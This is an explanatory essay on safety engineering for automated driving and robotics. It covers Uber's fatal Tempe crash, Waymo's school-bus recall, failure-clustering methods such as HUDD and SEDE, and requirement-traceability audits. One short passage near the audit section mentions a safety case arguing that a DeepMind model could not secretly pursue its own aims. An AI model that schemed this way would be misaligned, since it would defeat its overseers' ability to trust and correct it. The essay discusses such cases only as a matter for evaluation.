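Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. The following estimates use the NTSB's figures but are not its own. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was that far from the woman about 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted her path correctly when it classified her as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time.

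By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres were left. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking beyond the limits. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this delay action suppression. The car travelled about 19 of the 22 metres during that second.

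After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. But the software treated a situation as an emergency only if the limits were already too low to prevent a collision, and a second later the car would usually need to brake even harder. The rule could therefore lead to firm braking only if the danger had eased during the delay. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

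Uber suppressed the car's actions because it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for nothing. The SMIRK team called this hazard ghost braking. The delay could therefore be traced back to a real hazard, but it worsened the opposite one, braking too late for a real obstacle. Uber relied on the driver to handle that hazard, yet the software did not alert the driver when the delay began.

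The car could brake harder than the software allowed. The police estimated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. Uber's software switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

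Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow when the systems conflicted. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequencies and working out a priority rule with Volvo.

### The safety driver and the company

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

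Uber's safety argument depended on drivers paying attention, and the company had evidence that some did not. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Even so, it rarely checked the videos from inside the cars. In September and October 2017, it also went from two people in each car to one, partly because a new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events. It had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

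The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of drivers, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, criticizes the list for omitting the driving software. This criticism of the list is fair, but the NTSB's separate findings do cover the software's limitations and Uber's failure to manage their risk.

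### Which links failed in Tempe

The NTSB's evidence can be sorted by the terms of ISO 21448.

| Kind of cause | In the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A person crosses away from a crosswalk, pushing a bicycle |
| Insufficiencies of specification | No goal of crossing for people outside crosswalks; earlier positions discarded when the class changes; a one-second delay; no hard braking just to soften a collision |
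| Insufficiency of performance | The software never recognises the woman as a pedestrian and keeps changing her class |
| Organisational causes | Inadequate risk assessment; one driver per car; few checks on drivers; Volvo's emergency braking switched off without a full replacement |

The root cause of the misclassification is unknown. The bicycle may have confused the classifier, or the training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles, but the NTSB describes no experiment to distinguish these explanations. Darkness may also have contributed. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, although the lidar, which supplies its own light, had detected her well before then.

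To prevent the crash, Uber would have needed a chain like this:

| Step | What the chain needed | State of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | People cross between intersections, by day and night | Present: Uber trained its drivers for jaywalkers |
| Scenario to requirement | Predict that a person may cross anywhere, and keep the earlier positions if the class changes | Missing |
| Requirement to data | Recordings of people crossing outside crosswalks, some of them with bicycles | Cannot be known |
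| Requirement to test | Drive at 45 mph towards a person who is crossing, and check that the car brakes in time | Cannot be known for the period before the crash |
| Hazard to emergency braking | Brake hard for a person, even if a collision is unavoidable | Inadequate: the rule dealt mainly with false alarms |
| Assumption to supervision | Show that drivers pay attention and can react in time | Inadequate: Uber had a policy but seldom checked it |

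Uber ran a test of this kind afterward. In a simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. By then Uber had made jaywalking a possible goal for pedestrians, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and altered how the software combined its sensor data. The simulation tested these changes together, so it can't show which was decisive, and it covers only the crash that engineers already knew about.

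### What Uber could have known

A missing link is easy to name after a crash. Nobody at Uber could have predicted this exact series of classes or seen a warning in the crash history, since the NTSB found no pedestrian injuries or deaths on that stretch in ten years. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but even if none of those trips had led to such a crash, they would show with 95% confidence only that one happens less than about once in 17,000 trips with safety drivers there to prevent it.

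Uber knew before the crash that its test vehicles would meet pedestrians outside crosswalks. Safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving, and Uber used motorised dummies to train drivers to look out for them. At the crash site, a brick path across the median looked like a walkway, even though signs told people not to cross there. Uber had also placed no restriction on testing at night. It could have used what it already taught its drivers to write a software requirement for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

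In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, PBL similarly argues that hazard identification would surely have exposed the unsuitable object categories. He finds it hard to believe that the software had no category for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software could, however, classify such a person as a pedestrian but had no goal to assign to them, so reviewing only the list of categories might have missed the problem.

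The discarded positions were harder to foresee, but Uber could have found the problem without anticipating a woman with a bicycle. Engineers could have searched recordings for moving objects whose class changed, and counted how often the software then predicted that those objects would stay still. In Tempe, this happened several times in less than five seconds. A later section describes how to automate such searches.

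### A courtesy rule and a stopped school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to remain stopped. This duty also applied to the driverless Waymo cars that now carry passengers there. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports about one incident. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near students getting off, and turned left around it past the extended stop arm.

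Waymo gave its explanation on 10 December, when it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a conflict between two rules. Waymo's cars must wait for a stopped school bus, but they must also avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The second rule had not caused cars to pass stopped school buses before a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict the intentions of other road users. After that change, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the way.

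Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and dates the first known incident to 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October a company committee decided on an urgent fix, which reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The fix stopped the cars from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November.

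This explanation is more specific than anything the NTSB found about the classifier in Tempe, because it identifies a mechanism and the release that activated it. An engineer with access to the software could test it by replaying the same encounters with the old and new prediction methods, but the filing does not report such an experiment. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that occurred before the August release reached the cars would need another explanation, but the article does not give the individual dates.

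### Violations after the fix

The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 since the start of the school year. The number after the fix depends on where the count begins. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* cites five in November and one on 1 December as evidence that violations continued after software updates. But Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* puts the number after the update at four or more by late January. An exact count would require matching each incident to the car's software version, which NHTSA requested from Waymo.

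The best-documented incident after the fix had a different cause from the one in the recall. On 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

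Even if the fix for the conflict between the rules works perfectly, it might not stop cars from passing school buses. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the issue. He is right that the hazard remained, since cars continued to pass buses, but this doesn't show that Waymo misidentified the cause of the earlier incidents. The later incidents may have different causes, as the missed pedestrians in Burton's table do.

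Waymo may also have lacked data on the buses themselves. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that in December, company staff and Austin school officials discussed how to collect data on the buses' different light patterns. Because the meeting came after the fix, it suggests that Waymo still wanted more examples of the lights, but it doesn't show that a shortage of examples caused any violation.

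NHTSA has opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny, a website that says it read the agency's filing, gives the opening date as 6 November 2026 in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

The fix may still have helped. Only about two months passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the completion of the fix, and the period since then is much longer. In a hypothetical case with ten incidents in those two months and eleven in the next ten months, most incidents would come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by almost 80%. To compare the rates properly, NHTSA would need to know how many times the cars encountered a stopped school bus, which it also asked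 Waymo to report.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure, since Waymo's first known incident did not lead to one.

Waymo also claims that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations in Austin in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But people drive far more of the cars there, so only a comparison of violations per encounter with a school bus could support the claim.

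The NTSB began a separate investigation in January 2026. CBS News reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

### Which links failed at Waymo

| Step | What the chain needed | State of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A bus stops with its lights flashing or its stop arm out | Present: the cars often slowed or stopped at first |
| Scenario to requirement | Wait until the signals are off, even if the car seems to be in the way | Inadequate: a second rule could override the first |
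| Requirement to changed software | Repeat the school-bus tests when the prediction method changes | Cannot be known |
| Requirement to data | Recordings of different buses, lights and stop arms | Cannot be known |
| Fix to test | Show that the cars now stay stopped | Present, but its adequacy is still under investigation |
| Requirement to remote assistance | Prevent one wrong answer from sending the car past the bus | Inadequate on 12 January 2026 |

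The third row is the most important unknown. Waymo may have had no link between the prediction method and the school-bus requirement, so that nobody repeated the school-bus tests before the August release. A company with a missing link like this has to record which requirements depend on each component. Or Waymo may have repeated the tests with scenes in which the cars happened to wait correctly. The link would then have been inadequate, and a company with that problem has to write better tests.

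The test of the fix is also hard to judge. Waymo's recall filing says the company deployed the software after "successful validation", but doesn't describe the scenes or the pass criterion. The validation may have covered only the conflict between the rules. If so, it was a good way to check the repair but gave little evidence that cars would meet the requirement to stay stopped.

### What Waymo could have known

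Waymo can also reasonably argue that its failure was harder to foresee than it looks in hindsight. The rule about priority vehicles had caused no known problem until engineers changed a different part of the software, and a large driving system has an enormous number of such combinations. The failure may also have been too rare to show up in a small set of tests. Waymo says its cars have "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000, and the 12 citations over about seven weeks represent 12 failures, the cars failed about once in 1,200 encounters. A test of 100 randomly chosen encounters would then have missed the problem 92% of the time. The true failure rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

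However, engineers don't have to choose tests at random. Analysis could have revealed the conflict before testing, because the car had to wait for the bus but also avoid holding it up. STPA, the hazard analysis method based on control, includes checking whether an action could stop too early, and a car that waits for a bus and then leaves too soon is an obvious example. Developers had also long known that school buses deserved attention. In 2018, Uber's safety drivers used a tablet to record unusual events, and the NTSB gave a stopped school bus as an example.

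Waymo had even less reason to be surprised by the incident with the remote assistant. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked the company what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses, and what criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed. A remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer 40 days later.

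## Finding the cause behind failing images and vehicle recordings

The investigators in Tempe had one crash to explain, but a development team more often has thousands of test images that its network got wrong, or a truck that stopped in a mine for no obvious reason. The team has to find the cause before it can write a requirement that addresses it. "Cause" can mean a feature that the failures share (such as dark clothing), a shared feature that triggers them, or a specific gap in the data or design that leads to them. Most automated methods find only shared features, although their developers often call the result a root cause.

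### Grouping failures by what the network responds to

Engineers used to look through failing images one at a time for something in common. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg automated part of this work in 2020, together with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, introduced a method called HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, where DNN stands for deep neural network). It works in four steps:

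1. For each failing image, HUDD calculates how much every neuron contributed to the network's answer. The values for one layer of the network form a grid $H$, called a heatmap.
2. It measures how much two images $a$ and $b$ differ by comparing their heatmaps cell by cell: $d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(H^a_{ij}-H^b_{ij})^2}$.
3. It merges similar images into groups, and chooses the number of groups beyond which further splitting would hardly make them more uniform.
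4. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the most uniform groups. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group.

HUDD uses the inner layers because they tend to filter out irrelevant details such as the background.

Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks, which detected gaze direction, closed eyes, head pose, facial landmarks, eyeglasses and traffic signs. The gaze network had 5,371 failing images, which HUDD sorted into 16 groups. An engineer who looks at five images per group sees 80, or 1.5% of the total. For the other networks, the share was between 4% and 23%.

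Two of the gaze groups show why this sorting is useful. Both contained images the network had labelled "top centre". In one group, the eye was looking close to the boundary between "top centre" and "top right", so more training images near that boundary might help. In the other, the eye was looking straight ahead, and the network had no class for that. The engineers would have to add this class before more images could correct the error.

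Fahmy and colleagues checked the groups using simulated images, for which they knew the exact settings. They listed values likely to cause errors, such as a head turned fully to one side. Images clustered near a listed value in 87% of the gaze groups, 88% of the head-pose groups and 57% of the closed-eye groups. The faces in two head-pose groups had visible teeth in common, a feature that was not on the list and never appeared in the training images.

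However, the check compares each group only with the other failures, not with images the network classified correctly, so visible teeth could be common among those images too.

### More images or the right images

HUDD also selects new, unlabelled images for retraining. It picks those most similar to the groups of failing images, and people label only these. It then duplicates images from the smaller groups so that rare problems count as much as common ones. Fahmy and colleagues compared this approach with two simpler methods that used the same number of labelled images but drew them at random. They repeated the retraining ten times.

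| Network | Original accuracy | Best random method | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD gave the best result every time, but its lead was only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. For five of the six networks, most of the gain came from having more images. If retraining on the images HUDD selects raises accuracy by 30 points, random images would have raised it by almost 29, so the rise alone is weak evidence that a team has found the root causes.

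Much of the largest gains may come from training on more faces. The head-pose and landmark networks were originally trained on six simulated faces and tested on a seventh. The new images added two more faces, regardless of which method selected the images. If the root cause was a shortage of faces, grouping the failing test images could not have revealed it, because they all showed the same face.

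### Describing a group by simulator settings

HUDD leaves the engineer to spot what the images in a group have in common. An engineer might notice that all the heads are turned left but overlook the angle of the light. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, therefore added a simulator. Their method, SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs), starts with the groups from HUDD. For each group, it runs three searches:

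1. It looks for varied simulated images with heatmaps that place them in the group.
2. It looks for similar images that the network gets wrong.
3. For each of these, it looks for the most similar image that the network gets right.

A program then learns rules that use the simulator settings to separate the images the network gets wrong from those it gets right. For example, one rule is that the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees. SEDE can generate more images that fit the rule and use them to retrain the network.

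An engineer can put a rule like this into a requirement and estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, a follow-up from 2023, treats each group as a usage scenario in which the network is likely to fail. Engineers then judge how likely the scenario is, how it affects safety and what countermeasures are possible.

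Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two head-pose networks and one landmark network. The networks were trained mainly on simulated images, but the failures came from real photographs. The rules identified conditions in which accuracy fell by up to 80%, and retraining raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The searches took 80 hours with a simple simulator and 400 with a more detailed one. The real head-pose images showed only two people, one used for training and one for testing, so some rules may apply only to the person used for testing.

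SEDE can describe a failure only with the settings its simulator has. For one of the ten landmark groups, it generated no matching images. Similarly, it will never produce a rule about dark coats if its simulator can't change the colour of a coat.

A rule can also include a feature that has no effect. In one example, the rule requires the head to be turned and also tilted up by more than 10 degrees. Only the turn separates the failures from the successes, because the upward tilt occurs in both. SEDE adds the tilt because all the failing images have it. To find out whether the tilt matters, someone would have to level the head and leave everything else unchanged.

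Fahmy and colleagues use "root cause" for what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition. A turned head can trigger a failure, but the underlying cause might be a shortage of turned heads in the training data or a camera mounted at the wrong angle.

### Testing a cause: pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk

Each meaning of "cause" needs its own test and supports a different kind of requirement.

| Claim | Test | Requirement it can support |
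|---|---|---|
| The failures share a feature | Compare them with the successes | Measure the miss rate separately for this group |
| The feature triggers the failure | Change only that feature | Limit the miss rate under this condition, or take the condition out of the ODD |
| The failure comes from a particular gap | Retrain with only that gap closed | Close the gap, for example through a dataset requirement |

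Consider the pedestrian detector again, with invented numbers. It misses 100 of 4,000 people in a test, and 60 of those 100 wore dark clothes at dusk. This sounds like a clear pattern, but if 60% of all the people in the test wore dark clothes at dusk, it would mean nothing. The engineers therefore count the people the detector found as well:

| | Light clothes | Dark clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 15 of 1,500 missed (1%) | 15 of 1,500 missed (1%) |
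| Dusk | 10 of 500 missed (2%) | 60 of 500 missed (12%) |

Of the people the detector missed, 60% wore dark clothes at dusk, compared with 11% of those it found. Most of the failures therefore share a feature that is uncommon among the successes.

This doesn't show that the clothes caused the misses. People tend to wear dark coats in winter, and the winter recordings may also have more rain, more glare or a dirtier lens. The comparison of rainy and clear lidar recordings had the same weakness.

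To test the effect of clothing alone, the engineers could ask someone to walk past the car twice at dusk, a minute apart, once in a light coat and once in a dark coat of the same cut. The order should vary between people, because the light fades between the walks. Suppose 200 people do this in different places, and the detector misses 4 of them in both coats, 22 only in the dark coat and 2 only in the light one. If the colour made no difference, the 24 people missed in only one coat should split about evenly. A split at least this lopsided towards the dark coat would then occur less than once in 50,000 such tests, so the dark coat almost certainly contributes to the failure. Repeating the walks at noon would show whether dusk is also necessary.

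Changing the coat's colour in recorded images would take less work, but the detector might react to traces of the editing. The engineers could check for this by changing some light coats to another light colour. The battery test did not have this problem, because it changed only one bit.

Several causes could still explain why people in dark coats at dusk are a problem. The training data may contain too few examples of them, annotators may have missed them when labelling, or the camera may set its exposure so that a dark coat disappears into the background.

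To test for a shortage of examples, the team retrains the detector in two ways. One version gets 2,000 additional images of people in dark clothes at dusk. The other gets 2,000 images from the same streets and evenings, but of people in light clothes. HUDD's random methods show why this second version is necessary, since extra images of any kind can raise accuracy. On new recordings of people in dark clothes at dusk, the results might be:

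| Detector | Missed |
|---|---|
| Original | 12% |
| With extra people in light clothes | 10% |
| With extra people in dark clothes | 4% |

The additional streets and evenings account for 2 percentage points of the improvement, and the dark clothes for another 6. If both versions had missed 10%, the team would next have had to check the labels or the camera. The team should repeat the training several times, because two networks trained on the same data can differ by chance.

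Extra images can partly make up for a poor camera, because the network learns to recognise fainter outlines. So although the experiment shows that more examples reduce the misses, a different camera setting might reduce them further.

### From generated layouts to triggering conditions

HUDD and SEDE need existing failures as input. A newer approach uses language models to look for failures and describe them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) tests this approach on a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order in a circular room without hitting any obstacles.

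One language model proposes layouts of tiles and obstacles, and a second criticises them. The framework then runs the revised layouts in the simulator. If the robot succeeds in 45 or fewer of 50 runs, crashes more than 24 times or reaches fewer than 75% of the tiles, the first model proposes similar layouts. Otherwise, it proposes different ones. The whole system runs on a laptop.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed 82.0% and 79.6% of its runs in the two random sets. In the language model's layouts, it completed a smaller share and had more collisions. But the language model usually placed 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most it was supposed to use, while the random generators often used fewer. Comparing the language model's layouts with random ones that always have 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would show how much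 of the difference comes from how the obstacles and tiles are arranged.

To find triggering conditions, Hodge and colleagues look for common themes in the language model's descriptions of the worst layouts. Two of the three worst have "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point", which the researchers record as a triggering condition. The results of these three layouts, each over 50 runs, support the conclusion only partly:

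| Layout, as described | Collisions | Runs out of time | Wrong tile | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster near the start | 144 | 2 | 5 | −42.9 |
| Refined version with fewer obstacles near the start | 89 | 15 | 7 | −105.8 |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre | 6 | 4 | 10 | −40.2 |

If the cluster near the start were the main trigger, thinning it out should help. The robot had fewer collisions in the refined version, but it ran out of time more often and its average reward was much lower. The third layout has fewer obstacles near the centre, where the robot starts, yet it is still among the worst. Moving only the cluster would be a better test.

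The researchers also record a second triggering condition, in which obstacles block access to a tile and the robot has to reverse. They link the resulting collisions to a design gap, the lack of a rear-facing sensor. This is plausible, but nobody added such a sensor and reran the layouts. Training is another possible cause, because all the training obstacles had size 1, whereas those in the test layouts could be up to three times as large. Hodge and colleagues plan to use the generated layouts for further training and then retest the robot. To separate these explanations, they would have to change the sensor and the training data one at a time.

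### Tracing faults in driverless mining trucks

When a vehicle fails in operation, engineers usually have one recording instead of hundreds of failing images. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents can help find the cause of such failures in Volvo Autonomous Solutions' driverless trucks.

An investigation starts with a short fault ticket, a recording that can run to several gigabytes, and the source code. The ticket gives a rough time and sometimes the reporter's theory. An agent removes the theory from the ticket and passes the theory to only one analyst, so that it can't mislead the others. The system then finds the last normal moment and the first error in the recording, and prepares a timeline of the events around them.

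Up to five language-model analysts work on this material separately. For example, one builds a fault tree and another traces the behaviour through the code. The system merges explanations that describe the same mechanism and ranks an explanation higher if several analysts reached it independently.

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 incidents that Volvo's engineers had already solved, using the code as it was just before each fix. For comparison, they gave a single agent the same language model, tools and code.

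| | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty module among the top three explanations | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Faulty file among the top three | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty function among the top three | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Faulty file in the first explanation | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

Naming the right file is easier than explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers who knew the fixes rated the group of analysts' top three explanations for each of the 12 cases. One engineer accepted at least one explanation in 9 cases, the other in only 4. In three cases, the system named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In two of these three, both engineers said the timeline still narrowed the search to the right area.

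The lead of two cases over the single agent is weak evidence. For the faulty file, the two systems differed in four incidents, with the group of analysts doing better in three and the single agent in one. Two equally good systems would produce a result at least this favourable to the group 31% of the time. Even in a random sample, 10 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 52% and 98%. Seegers and colleagues instead chose the incidents for variety, all from one company's software, and included only solved ones, which may leave out the hardest.

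### Defects in ordinary code

Seegers and colleagues do not count how many of the 12 defects were in learned components. The two they describe in detail were in ordinary code, and the fault types they list, such as geometry errors and wrong conditions, also suggest ordinary code.

In one of these incidents, a truck was supposed to stop before a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The actual defect was in a switch that let the software look for impassable ground only below a certain speed. The brief overspeed turned the search off, and the edge disappeared from the truck's data. The single agent followed the reporter's theory and missed the defect. One analyst in the group, who had not seen the theory, found the defect, but the system ranked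 this explanation third because no other analyst had reached it.

In the other incident, a truck stopped while unloading because its trailer was leaning too far. After a remote restart, it finished unloading at the same angle. The restart had created a new safety check that reported a safe angle until its timer ran out, and the truck finished before then.

The overspeed and the restart were triggering conditions, and the root causes were the faulty switch and the faulty check. Engineers can test such a root cause in ordinary code by changing the relevant lines and replaying the incident in simulation. The agents did not do this, so their explanations remained hypotheses until someone compared them with the known fix. Seegers and colleagues suggest generating simulated scenarios to test the explanations. They also mention ROCAS, an existing tool that reruns a scenario while changing software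 and physical parameters, but it needs a scenario that a simulator can replay.

If one of these trucks missed a person because its training data contained too few people in dusty clothes, naming the faulty file would help much less. The file would probably contain the network's weights, and an agent could name it correctly without knowing that dusty clothes were involved. The engineers would still have to compare the failure with successful detections, vary the dust and retrain the network before they could write a requirement for the missing images.

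## What an auditor can check across the artifacts

After a team finds a cause and writes a requirement for it, an outside auditor has to decide whether to accept the record. The auditor usually receives a requirements file, dataset descriptions, a model, some test logs and the links between them, and rarely has time to retrain the model.

The pedestrian detector from the earlier example must miss at most 5% of people in dark clothes at dusk. The auditor can check this requirement's links in six ways, listed from easiest to hardest.

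| Check | In the example | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The link exists | The requirement points to a test at dusk | Software |
| Its type is stated | The link says "is verified by" rather than "is related to" | Software can see that there is a type; a person has to see that it is the right one |
| Both ends are fixed versions | The test result names model 7 and dataset 3 | Software, if the record has a place for the versions |
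| The requirement has links in both directions | One link leads back to the shortage of dusk images, another forward to the test | Software |
| A reason is recorded | A note explains why the limit is 5% | Software can see that there is a note; a person has to read it |
| The evidence is strong enough | The test covers enough different people on streets like those the car will use | Mostly a person, with software doing the arithmetic |

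Searching for missing links needs no knowledge of pedestrians. Essam, Wael and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability*, write the search for requirements that no component implements as a formula:

$$\text{Gaps} = \{\, r \in R \mid \text{there is no } c \in C \text{ with } (r,c) \in E \,\}$$

Here $R$ is the set of requirements, $C$ the set of components and $E$ the set of links between them. The same search can find other kinds of gap if $C$ is replaced with a set of tests or data requirements. It would have found the missing column in SMIRK's matrix, but not the link to the wrong data requirement.

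*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) calls for a traceability matrix, change logs and a version history as evidence in a safety case. An auditor can use these for the checks up to and including the one on directions, but they don't show whether a link is valid. In the stop-sign use case, the link from average precision to the three safety requirements is documented with a reason, but a detector can reach the required average precision and still miss too many signs.

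### When the evidence is strong enough

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness as criteria for judging evidence. For the dusk test, the auditor would ask who chose the test images, whether they include children and rain, whether the result belongs to the current model, whether someone else repeating the test gets the same miss rate, and whether the streets resemble those in the ODD. Software can compare dates and repeat a test, but it can't determine whether one town's streets are representative of another's.

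It can help with sample size, though. If the detector misses 8 of 200 different people (4%), a program that only compares this rate with the 5% limit records a pass. But the 95% upper confidence bound on the true miss rate is about 7%. At an observed 4%, the team would need well over 1,000 people to support the claim that the true rate is below 5%. The test program could calculate the upper bound and report a pass only if it is below the limit.

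Developers of general-purpose AI have the same difficulty. Google DeepMind argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that the evaluations behind this argument were not tied to specific safety requirements or confidence targets.

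### Typed links in VNVSPEC

VNVSPEC, an open-source program for software teams, automates many of the easier checks. Arief, Akarma and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, where V&V stands for verification and validation. The program includes lists of clauses from ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 that a requirement can refer to, though it isn't specific to cars.

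A requirement in VNVSPEC has an identifier, a statement, a rationale, a method of verification and acceptance criteria. A link has a source, a target and a type, such as "derives from", "verifies" or "mitigates". The intended chain runs from a user's need to a technical requirement with a metric and a threshold, and then to a test. The test's outcome becomes an evidence record, which holds the requirement's identifier, the kind of activity, the time, the location of the supporting file and a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

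Under the default rule, a requirement with any inconclusive evidence and no failures gets an inconclusive verdict. According to *pytest Integration*, VNVSPEC's guide to connecting with a common Python test tool, a requirement that needs a test but has none also gets an inconclusive record. So the detector does not pass if nobody has run the dusk test.

Siemens' *Summary Verification Report* instead marks a design requirement as failed if even one of its linked verifications was not run. Both rules can stop a release, but "inconclusive" is more useful to an auditor because it separates a detector that needs testing from one that misses people and needs repair. Arief and colleagues extend the "inconclusive" rule to mathematical proofs about a network. If a proof tool can't guarantee that the output stays within its limits, the evidence is inconclusive, because the tool's estimate may be too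 loose. Only an actual input that pushes the output past those limits counts as a failure.

The evidence record is weaker on versions, because *Evidence and Assessment*, in VNVSPEC's documentation, lists no separate field for the dataset or model version. A team can put both in the general "details" field but isn't required to. *Traceability Requirements*, in the documentation of jamb, a tool for medical software, describes a test report that names the software version, the tester, the date, the computer and the test tools. This is closer to what an auditor needs, but the list doesn't include the dataset.

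### 36 requirements and 449 tests

Arief and colleagues evaluated VNVSPEC mainly by applying it to itself. 449 tests verify the 36 requirements in its specification, and the program assesses itself after every code change. If a change breaks the assessment, the developers undo the change rather than edit the specification. This policy matters because weakening a requirement is often the easiest way to satisfy it. In the latest released assessment, every requirement had passing evidence and none was inconclusive.

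Three months earlier, VNVSPEC's *Assessment Summary* (2026), dated 17 April, gave an overall verdict of inconclusive, with 37 passes and no failures. Of the 33 requirements at that time, 22 had passed, 7 had inconclusive evidence and 4 had none. One of the seven was the requirement for the inconclusive rule itself. The headline count of "7 inconclusive" leaves out the four requirements without evidence, so a reader has to go through the list to find all eleven. The inconclusive rule still worked as intended, since a looser one would have given an overall pass. An auditor comparing the two reports would want to know which new evidence closed each of the eleven.

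The checks are fast enough that a team could repeat them after every change. On a modest two-core computer, validating the whole specification took 0.54 seconds. For an artificial specification with 10,000 requirements, loading the file took 10.2 seconds, checking the wording 0.35 seconds and building the graph of links 0.12 seconds. Recording evidence added about 0.8 milliseconds per test. Running a detector on its test images would take far longer than these checks.

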